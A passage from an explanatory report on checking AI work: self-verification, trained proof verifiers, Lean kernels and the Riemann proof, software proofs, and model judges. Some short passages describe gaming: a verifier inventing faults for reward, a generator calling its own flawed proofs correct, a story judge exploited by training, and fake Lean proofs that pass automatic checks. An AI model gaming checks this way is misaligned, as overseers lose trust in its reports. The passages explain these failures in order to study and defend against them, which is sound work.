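Song and colleagues used older models without post-training. The newer reasoning models that Lu and colleagues tested gained little from checking their own answers, probably because they already check their work while solving. These models may be just as good at checking, but fewer errors remain for a second check to catch.

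Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning had a similar effect in a different kind of test in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They gave models a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and compared judging the words one at a time with writing out all the words that fit. They scored both on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises missing words and wrongly included ones. When models answered without reasoning first, judging beat listing by 0.34 for a model with 3 billion parameters and still by 0.29 for one with 72 billion. When GPT-5.1 reasoned first, its gap fell from 0.26 to 0.01. But reasoning did not reliably help models write test suites for programs, a task in which they were not given a short rule for separating right programs from wrong ones. Claude Opus still had a gap of about 0.10, and GPT-5.1 did not improve.

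### How training uses up the gap

Developers can deliberately turn a model's checking skill into skill at producing. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening. In its simplest form:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem.
2. The same model rates them, and the developers keep the one it rates highest.
3. The developers train the model to produce answers like the ones they kept.

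Sharpening makes a model more likely to write a good answer on its first attempt. It could already find that answer before training by writing many and choosing among them, so sharpening adds no information to the model.

Huang and colleagues mostly rate an answer by the probability that the model assigns to the whole of it. Because a model writes a piece of a word at a time, the most probable answer can be very hard to find, but a finished answer's probability is easy to calculate. In tests with seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 answers often beat the usual method of choosing the most probable next piece at each step. Training some of the models on the chosen answers also improved their accuracy. The main limit is that selection can only help if the model sometimes produces a good answer.

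The earlier worked example shows why the gap disappears. There, a solver was right 60% of the time, and about 82% of the solutions that the checker accepted were right. Suppose one model does both jobs. If training on the accepted solutions works perfectly, the model will now be right about 82% of the time. But if its verdicts stay the same, it will also accept everything it now produces, so checking again won't catch the errors in the remaining 18%.

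Song and colleagues observed roughly this when they repeatedly trained models on answers to school mathematics problems that the models themselves had produced and approved. The gap fell almost to zero in two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models' answers also became less varied. The models became more likely to find a right answer when given only a few attempts, but less likely to find one when given many. Song and colleagues suggest that the models were rejecting rare but correct answers.

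Sharpening can also work where there is no answer key. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write fiction, with a frozen copy of the original model judging which of two stories was better. With a fixed rubric, the scores kept rising after the stories stopped improving, because the model had learned what the judge scored highly. Motwani and colleagues therefore started with one criterion and added another every 100 training steps, giving the newest criterion half the weight. The model then kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

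That is good evidence that a small model's judgement of writing drew on something the model was not using when it wrote. It is weaker evidence about how far the method can go, because the trained model was compared with the same small model before training, and the judge never improved.

### Training a model to check

Training a model to solve problems often does little to improve its ability to check solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5 at each of three sizes, one to solve mathematics problems and the other to judge its own solutions. They then had all the copies judge solutions from a different model. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with Qwen3-4B on written proofs, counting a check as correct only if the model labelled every step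 of the proof correctly.

| Model | Checking score before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (proofs) | 48.2% | 48.3% | 74.7% |

In the largest model, however, practice at solving improved checking almost as much as practice at checking did, so the pattern in the small models may not hold at every size. Practice at checking improved solving more consistently. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the Qwen2.5 models trained only to check became about as good at solving as those trained to solve, and their solutions were shorter. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in a much more advanced model, which learned to solve faster when its developers added phases of training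 in checking.

Frontier models that are better at solving problems are also not always better at checking solutions. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), Kong, Wu and colleagues had models write university-level proofs and judge proofs that experts had marked. Claude Opus 4.8 was among the best at writing undergraduate proofs, with a score of 59, but accepted 62% of the flawed proofs it judged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 54 at writing and accepted only 29% of the flawed proofs. A general model's checking score may therefore reflect how much its developers trained it to check more than how well a model of its ability could check.

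The most detailed public account of such training is *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The paper describes three connected systems that the laboratory built for mathematical proofs.

They first trained a verifier. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verifier for matching the mathematicians' scores.

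The verifier could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing the reasons. So the mathematicians also scored the verifier's written criticisms, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that a correct verdict with made-up faults earned little. The average quality score of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verdicts. However, those quality scores came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to raise them.

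The third system was the generator, which writes proofs. At first it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them. Shao and colleagues therefore required it to write an assessment after each proof, and rewarded both:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

A generator that rates a fatally flawed proof as perfect gets a reward of 0. If its assessment describes the flaw accurately, it gets 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The generator therefore gets the highest reward by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes.

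As the generator improved, it made mistakes that the verifier often missed on a first reading. The team then ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier confirm any faults it reported. They used the confirmed faults, or the lack of any, as labels for the next round of training. In effect, they kept the gap open by using more computing power for checking.

Mathematicians graded the final results. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90, and solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It produced and checked many proofs for each problem, and the scores don't show how much of its success came from better checking.

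Developers also train judges for everyday questions. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach Llama models to pick the better of two answers. They needed 22,000 pairs in which they already knew the better answer. For mathematics, the worse answer reached the wrong result. For chat, they had a model alter the user's request and answer the altered version, which gave a fluent response to the wrong question. To stop the judge from favouring whichever answer came first, they also rewarded it for choosing correctly in both orders.

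Training on artificial pairs made the 70-billion-parameter model much better at spotting mistakes but hardly better at predicting what people like. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 60.0%, while the 8-billion-parameter model's rose from 32.3% to 42.0%. Guessing would score about 25%, because a judge had to pick the right answer in both orders of a pair to get credit. On a test of which answers human users had preferred, the larger model only went from 65.9% to 66.3%.

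### What the training needs from people

In mathematics, the need for human labels is shrinking. Shao and colleagues needed expert scores to train their first verifier and meta-verifier, but used no human labels in the last two rounds. When they checked the automatic labels, they found that these agreed well with expert judgement. Kong and colleagues trained a strong proof checker with about 2,000 expert annotations. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes a method that accepts labels when several models agree and has people audit the results. This method cut the annotation work more than twelvefold.

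Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a proof checker without human labels. They had Claude models write each step of a proof twice, once in ordinary language and once in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. If the Lean step failed for a mathematical reason, they labelled the ordinary-language step and all later ones as wrong. The trained checker reads only ordinary language. It scored 74.7% on their test, against 60.3% for the same model trained on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels of steps.

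Their own test favours their method, because the test's labels come from the same process. Their checker also scored higher than the one trained on human labels on *Hard2Verify*, where experts supplied the labels, by 73% to 63%. But the one trained on human labels scored higher on another benchmark, by 83% to 75%. The automatic labels also contain many mistakes. Another model audited a sample from one of the main categories of error and judged that 13 of the 30 steps labelled as wrong were correct. Given these mistakes, training on the labels worked surprisingly well.

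Other methods replace the labels with something people have often already produced. A model finds mistakes more easily when it can see a correct solution, so Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, train a checker to give the same feedback without the solution as it gives when it can see one. On science problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had failed to solve, feedback from the trained checker raised accuracy from 1.5% to 21%, while feedback from the untrained checker raised it only to 2.1%. No one had to grade the feedback, but the method needs reference solutions. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, don't need even reference answers. They take the most common answer from a model's repeated attempts and reward that answer only if a formal checker can prove it.

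These savings depend on another source of ground truth, such as a formal checker or a known solution. Artificial labels are a poorer substitute for human ones when the standard is what people want, as in the preference test where Whitehouse and colleagues' scores barely changed. People may also be needed to notice when a standard has changed, since a model can keep accepting an old answer after it has learned the new one.

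### What a closing gap means for human checkers

When the gap closes, a model can no longer improve much by relying on its own verdicts, but new information from outside may let it improve further. Wu and Raghunathan used feedback from their checker to train a solver that had stopped improving under ordinary training. Its accuracy on hard problems rose from 37% to 48%, even when it was tested without feedback, while more ordinary training gave no improvement. Most of this kind of gain remained when the solver used its own feedback instead, but in both cases the reward still depended on known answers.

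The size of the gap doesn't show how the model compares with people, even when the gap has closed. The gap is small for old lottery numbers, which the models can neither recall nor recognise, and also for recent share prices, which they both recall and recognise well. In the sharpening example, a person would help only by catching some of the 18% of solutions that the model approves even though they are wrong.

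Even if the model needs an outside checker, that checker doesn't have to be human. The models Lu and colleagues tested gained most from checkers in other model families, so to be needed, a person has to check better than those models too.

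## Checks a computer can run: proofs and tests

Ordinary computer programs, such as proof checkers in mathematics and tests in programming, can do some checking without a person or a language model. In this kind of work, people have already given up most of the line-by-line checking, and their remaining job is to decide what the program should check.

### How a proof checker works

Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians, dates from 2013. A proof goes through it in roughly these stages:

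1. Someone writes a formal statement of the theorem, using definitions precise enough for a computer. Many of these come from Mathlib, a library of about 2.5 million lines that human experts check.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof. It can call on tactics, which are programs that fill in routine steps.
3. Lean expands the proof into a long series of elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from a fixed set of rules. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

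The kernel rejects any false step, even if a tactic has a bug or an AI guesses wildly, so nobody has to read the proof. The software engineer Adam Langley (2026) writes in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is right, all that matters in theory is that a proof exists.

A proof-checking kernel without bugs never accepts an invalid proof, so an AI can safely keep retrying until the kernel accepts an attempt. This probably helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in formal mathematics.

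Real kernels do have bugs, and AI agents are good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (Leonardo de Moura, 2026) refers to two reports from August 2026 on flaws in Lean's official kernel. Lean's developers have since added four more kernels to the standard download. Under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved that it can't accept a contradiction. The official kernel checked this proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent.

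Con-leche could still fail because of a bug in the compiler that turns its code into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. Checking AI proofs with a kernel that AI wrote is somewhat circular, but a false proof would have to exploit flaws in several kernels, written by different people in different languages, to pass them all.

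### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A kernel can't tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Take the Goldbach conjecture of 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Here is a plausible attempt to write it in Lean:

```
∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime → q.Prime → p + q = n
```

At a glance, this says that for every even n above 2 there are primes p and q that add up to n. But the arrows mean "if … then". The line asks only for two numbers that add up to n *if* they are both prime. Choose 4 for both. Since 4 isn't prime, the condition never applies, and the statement is true for every n. Lean would rightly accept this proof, which has nothing to do with Goldbach's problem. The correct version has "and" in place of the last two arrows:

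```
∀ n : ℕ, n > 2 → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n
```

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of the opposite mistake in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's faulty version covers all natural numbers, which include 0 in Lean, so setting a, b and c to 0 refutes it. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it.

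A mistake that makes a statement too weak is harder to notice than one that makes it false. Every attempt to prove a false statement fails, which usually exposes the mistake, but a weaker statement is easier to prove, and the checker accepts the proof.

Sonny built seven tiny files for *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* to show which checks catch which tricks. Lean reported success on all seven, although five appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one that 1 is a prime number. Listing the axioms, the assumptions a proof rests on, exposed two of the six fakes. Running the finished proofs through the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, exposed a third, which had skipped that step. The other three had changed the meaning of a definition or a type of number. They passed every automatic check, including one by a separately written kernel, and only someone who read the statement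 and its definitions could catch them.

Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any AI-written Lean proof:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

Computers can answer the last three almost entirely on their own.

### The Riemann hypothesis

These questions had their biggest test eight days after Buzzard posted them. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the release was 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

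Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started checking it that day and published a timed log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

| 20 November, UTC | Result |
|---|---|
| 16:43 | All 175,187 files compile without errors |
| about 18:17 | Lean's own kernel accepts every file |
| 19:05 | nanoda, an independently written kernel, accepts the whole proof |
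| 21:19 | con-leche accepts the whole proof and confirms that it proves the intended formal statements |
| about 21:55 | lean4lean, another kernel, accepts every file |

The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Con-leche checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. A person reading one line a second, without sleeping, would need more than six months to read it.

Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run the checks, but the verdicts came from the kernels, so Claude was not marking its own work. Sutherland also posted the files and commands needed to repeat the checks. By the next afternoon dozens of people had compiled the code themselves, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude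 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported the same result from separate checks at the University of Waterloo.

People had done the remaining work, checking the statement, before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes Mathlib's formal version of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined carefully. It is two lines long and states that any input at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2, leaving aside the negative even numbers and 1. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge and Claude proved was Mathlib's, so neither could have made the problem easier by rewording it.

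The release also included a proof of a generalized hypothesis about a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, with its own statements of that hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines these statements by removing one clause at a time and working out what else each would then cover. In two of them, replacing a "less than" sign with "less than or equal to" would include real zeros off the critical line, making the statement false. Rubinstein also explains why the statements match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

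On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. A day later Rubinstein reported that the new proof had passed in all six kernels.

On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without Lean. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Even if they had found none, mathematicians would have needed months to read the proof before they could trust it.

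### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI warned in its notes to the release that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

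Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel would have stopped at the wrong sign, because the next step would not have followed. The three withdrawals are a tiny share of the 722 manuscripts, but they reflect only the errors found by the next day.

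Even when a paper came with Lean code, the code did not always check the main result. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with code, and for about 38 of them, or one in eight, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formal versions were finished.

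The release differed from the Riemann proof in who had checked the work before it became public. Hundreds of results appeared at once, and more than a month later nobody had systematically asked Buzzard's questions about them. Running a kernel takes little compute, but someone who understands the subject has to compare each formal statement with its paper, and few people will do that for a result that isn't famous.

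### Proofs about software

The same method works for programs. A programmer states a property, such as "this program never reads memory it shouldn't", and a proof checker checks a proof that the program has that property. Until recently, almost no one did this because it took so much work. Langley recalls that the engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the software.

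AI has reduced the work that proofs require. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, shared components that programmers use to build other software. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

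Anthropic and Theorem derived each library's specification from its existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library large numbers of odd inputs and checks for crashes. It can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ of just 100 bytes. The researchers automatically converted each test into a formal claim about every input up to a size limit, which Claude then had to prove.

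EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 of these test programs, once compiled, exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs hold within a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V, a type of processor.

That is a strong guarantee about a narrow property. It doesn't cover parts of a library that the test programs never call, and it doesn't automatically carry over to the same code compiled for the processors in most laptops. A library that misreads a date but exits normally still satisfies the specification, unless one of its internal checks detects the error.

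The work was useful even where a proof failed at first. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading files, that let certain inputs overflow its memory. In one case, Claude also proved something closer to full correctness, namely that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows the published standard for its format. That proof was possible because someone had already written down what zlib should do.

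### What passing tests leaves out

Most software has tests but no proofs. A program can pass its tests and still be wrong on other inputs, as the faulty programs in Stroebl and colleagues' paper were. Even if a program works, people may not want to adopt it.

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether code that passes a project's tests would be accepted into the project. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, and a model's fix counts as a success if it passes the project's tests. METR asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written fixes for three of the projects and say whether they would accept them.

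Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of these. METR then divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

Some of those fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, failures that better tests might have caught. Others worked but fell short of the project's standards for code quality. An earlier METR study, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), found the same pattern on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, but none of the fixes METR reviewed was ready to use without changes. Common faults were missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy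 code.

Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and neither let the AI revise its work in response to a maintainer's comments, as a human contributor would. So we can't infer how often today's agents fail from the half that maintainers rejected. The lesson about tests is more durable, because a test suite checks only the parts of a maintainer's standard that someone has turned into code.

### What proofs don't provide

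Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks, because the real goal is understanding and solving a problem is only a proxy for it.

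The Riemann proof is a good example. Six kernels can confirm that the hypothesis is true without showing anyone why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with help from Claude and two other AI systems. Its second version, two days after the release, was 265 pages long and derived the hypothesis from one main inequality and results from the literature. It then reduced that inequality to thirteen claims, none of which it proved outright.

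How much this matters depends on what the proof is for. Mathematicians can now use the Riemann hypothesis as a step in other theorems, but to learn which other problems the method might solve, they have to understand the proof or ask an AI that does. AI already does some of the explaining, and it helped shorten the proof in five days. But if the aim is for people to understand mathematics, AI can only help them do it.

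People also still mostly decide which theorems are worth proving. According to Lean's website, AI writes and reviews the code in Tau Ceti, a fast-growing library of formal mathematics, but people set the library's direction with lists of what to formalize. OpenAI's model likewise worked on problems that mathematicians had already thought worth posing.

### Whether AI can write the specification too

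AI already does much of the translation from ordinary language into formal statements. Researchers give AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom, a problem in plain English, and it writes both the Lean statement and the proof (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). A separate checker then verifies each step of the proof, but not the translation. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers. This has an advantage over a mass release, because the author knows what the theorem should say.

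A short statement is easy to translate into a formal language. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, turned the known proof of that theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Buzzard had been leading a multi-year effort to do the same. The theorem's statement takes up only about one line, and nobody has to read the rest because Lean checks the proof.

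Other theorems need long definitions just to state them. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Axiom's system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

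Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A proof is evidence against one kind of mistake. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and the proof should fail. But if the definition of "simple group" were too narrow, the theorem would be easier to prove, as in the Goldbach example, and a proof would not be evidence that the statement is right.

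In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally hopeful about AI's role but fear that a rush to formalize everything would do lasting damage. Faulty definitions are an obvious way to cause such damage, because later theorems build on them and can all still pass the kernel.

We can test a definition without relying on someone to read it correctly. A definition of "prime" should let us prove that 2 and 3 are prime and that 1 and 4 are not. *The Twenty Lines* does something similar when it removes clauses from the Riemann statements. An AI can write and prove hundreds of such tests, which leaves people to decide whether the expected answers are right. In established mathematics, AI may soon do that too, because models have been trained on textbooks and papers that record what mathematicians mean by their terms.

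Software is harder, because its intended behaviour is often written nowhere. "It should not crash" applies to nearly every program, which is why Anthropic and Theorem could produce their specifications automatically. Logic bugs, in which a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, rarely cause the failures that automatic tools look for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. So models can work out some unwritten rules. Unless they ask the nurses, though, they will do worse on rules that nothing in the code or its documentation hints at, such as the nurses' preference for a predictable rota over a fair one.

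## AI models as graders when there is a reference answer or rubric

Most work has no specification that an ordinary program can check, but often someone has written a reference answer or a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. An AI model can grade new work against either one. In this kind of grading, the best models now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another, although they still accept a worrying share of bad work.

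### How a model judge works

A model judge is usually an ordinary language model with grading instructions. A typical check goes like this:

1. The judge receives the task, the candidate and something to compare it with, such as a short answer, a worked solution, a rubric or a rival candidate.
2. It writes out an analysis, for example by looking for each point the rubric requires.
3. It ends with a verdict in a fixed form, such as "correct", a mark out of seven, or the better of two candidates.
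4. An ordinary program reads the verdict and adds up the scores.

Short answers are the easiest for AI models to grade. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare models' final answers to Olympiad problems with the known answers. This mostly requires recognising the same answer in different notation, such as "all real numbers except −4" and "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)". Gemini agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 solutions and accepted only one of the 275 wrong ones.

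Rubrics allow the same approach for longer answers. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Chinese law. The owner of a car has mortgaged it to one creditor, pledged it to another, and failed to pay a garage that is now holding it. The question is who gets paid first. The rubric awards 8 points for saying that the garage's claim comes first and 10 for stating the full order, and it deducts points for putting the garage last. The sample answer scored 26 points for getting the order right but earned nothing on the criteria for citing articles of the civil code.

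The judge in that benchmark checks whether the answer meets each criterion, one at a time, and a program adds up the results to score the whole answer. This division of work makes very large checks practical. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results, used GPT-4.1 to check 3,474 summaries against 41,180 criteria, with a separate request for each criterion.

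Researchers test an AI judge by having experts grade a sample of the same work and measuring how often the judge agrees with them. They also measure how often the experts agree with one another, because a judge can't match two experts who give different grades.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison of model judges so far. It covers about 541,000 judgements from 21 models on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers, each labelled with the answer a human expert preferred. JudgeBench, the set of difficult pairs that Whitehouse and colleagues used, is labelled with the objectively correct answers. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is marked as better.

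The table shows how often some of the judges agreed with the labels on the first two, and how often their JudgeBench verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places.

| Judge | Agreement on MT-Bench | Agreement on JudgeBench | JudgeBench verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | not tested |
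| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 75.1% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1% | 92.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 2.0% |

On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored a little above the 50% expected from guessing, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly always right. On MT-Bench, the two models were less than two points apart, and 20 of the 21 judges scored between 80% and about 85%.

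The most likely reason is that the MT-Bench labels limit the scores. Suppose for every pair of answers, 85% of experts would prefer the same one, and each label comes from one expert. A judge that always picks the more popular answer will match 85% of the labels, and no judge can be expected to do better. Two experts would agree only 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). So a judge that never scores above 85% can still predict which answer most experts prefer better than a typical expert does.

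The flat scores could also mean that the models share preferences that differ from people's. Researchers would need several expert labels for each pair to tell the two explanations apart, by checking whether judges err mainly where experts disagree. In either case, a score of 85% on MT-Bench is weak evidence of how well a judge spots errors.

A judge's rank on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its rank on another. When Norman and colleagues ranked the judges by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from seventeenth to fifth. Some of this movement means little, because the MT-Bench scores are so close that a tiny difference can shift a judge several places. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top four on all three benchmarks.

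These results probably understate what some of the models can do. The researchers switched off or shortened the reasoning of most models that normally reason at length before answering, so that all the judges worked under similar conditions. The newest judge dates from March 2026.

### Position bias

A judge has position bias if it favours whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Researchers can detect it by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was less than a percentage point from 50%. Newer and larger models usually had less position bias, but GPT-5.4 was an exception, choosing one position about 58% of the time.

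Asking a judge the same question again won't show whether its verdict depends on the order of the answers, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be useless but perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges tested for consistency on MT-Bench, scoring 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Yet its verdict changed on more than a third of the JudgeBench pairs when the two answers were swapped.

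Users can guard against order effects by running every comparison in both orders and discarding any verdict that changes, though this doubles the number of judgements. For the best judges on JudgeBench, it would mean discarding about one pair in fifty.

Norman and colleagues also looked for a preference for longer answers, a well-known fault of earlier judges. They found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of the 21 models. They tested only one set of grading instructions, so the preference may reappear with different instructions.

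### The effect of ties

The paper's main warning is that raw agreement makes judges look much better than they are. On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to agreement by chance, but the arithmetic doesn't support that explanation.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. The researchers put chance agreement at about one third, because an MT-Bench label can be "first answer", "second answer" or "tie". But with those numbers kappa should be (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or about 0.77.

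Raw agreement leaves out every pair that the experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Without the ties, chance agreement is about one half, so kappa would be about 0.70. Correcting for chance accounts for roughly 15 points of the 34-point gap, and most of the rest probably comes from ties. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the same calculation gives a kappa of 0.91, close to the 0.90 that the paper reports.

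Much of the supposed weakness is therefore disagreement between AI judges and people about when two answers are equally good. This hardly matters when choosing between two drafts, since either will do if they really are equal. It matters more when checking whether a revision improved a draft, because a judge that rarely calls a tie will rate the revision better or worse where people see no difference.

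### Grading mathematical proofs

Proofs are harder to grade than short answers because a proof can reach the right conclusion through bad reasoning. Luong and colleagues built ProofAutoGrader, which gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the candidate proof, a reference solution and marking guidelines written for that problem. They compared its marks with those of human experts on 840 proofs by 14 models. The correlation between the grader's and the experts' average marks for each model was 0.96 on a basic set of problems and 0.93 on an advanced set. Across 170 of Google's internal systems, it was 0.87.

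These are correlations between averages over 30 problems, so many individual mistakes cancel out. A grader that failed one good proof in ten at random would still rank the models in roughly the right order, but it would wrongly fail some students' proofs. The actual grader sometimes missed errors in the overall logic of a proof or marked down correct proofs that took an unusual route. The researchers recommend using it to assist human graders when individual marks matter.

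They also released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs that experts marked out of seven, to test judges on individual proofs. In their own test, the judges saw only the problem and the proof, and had to place each proof in one of four classes from "incorrect" to "correct". OpenAI's o3 did best, classifying 54.0% of the proofs correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 44.3% correctly. Guessing would get about 25%, since the classes were about the same size.

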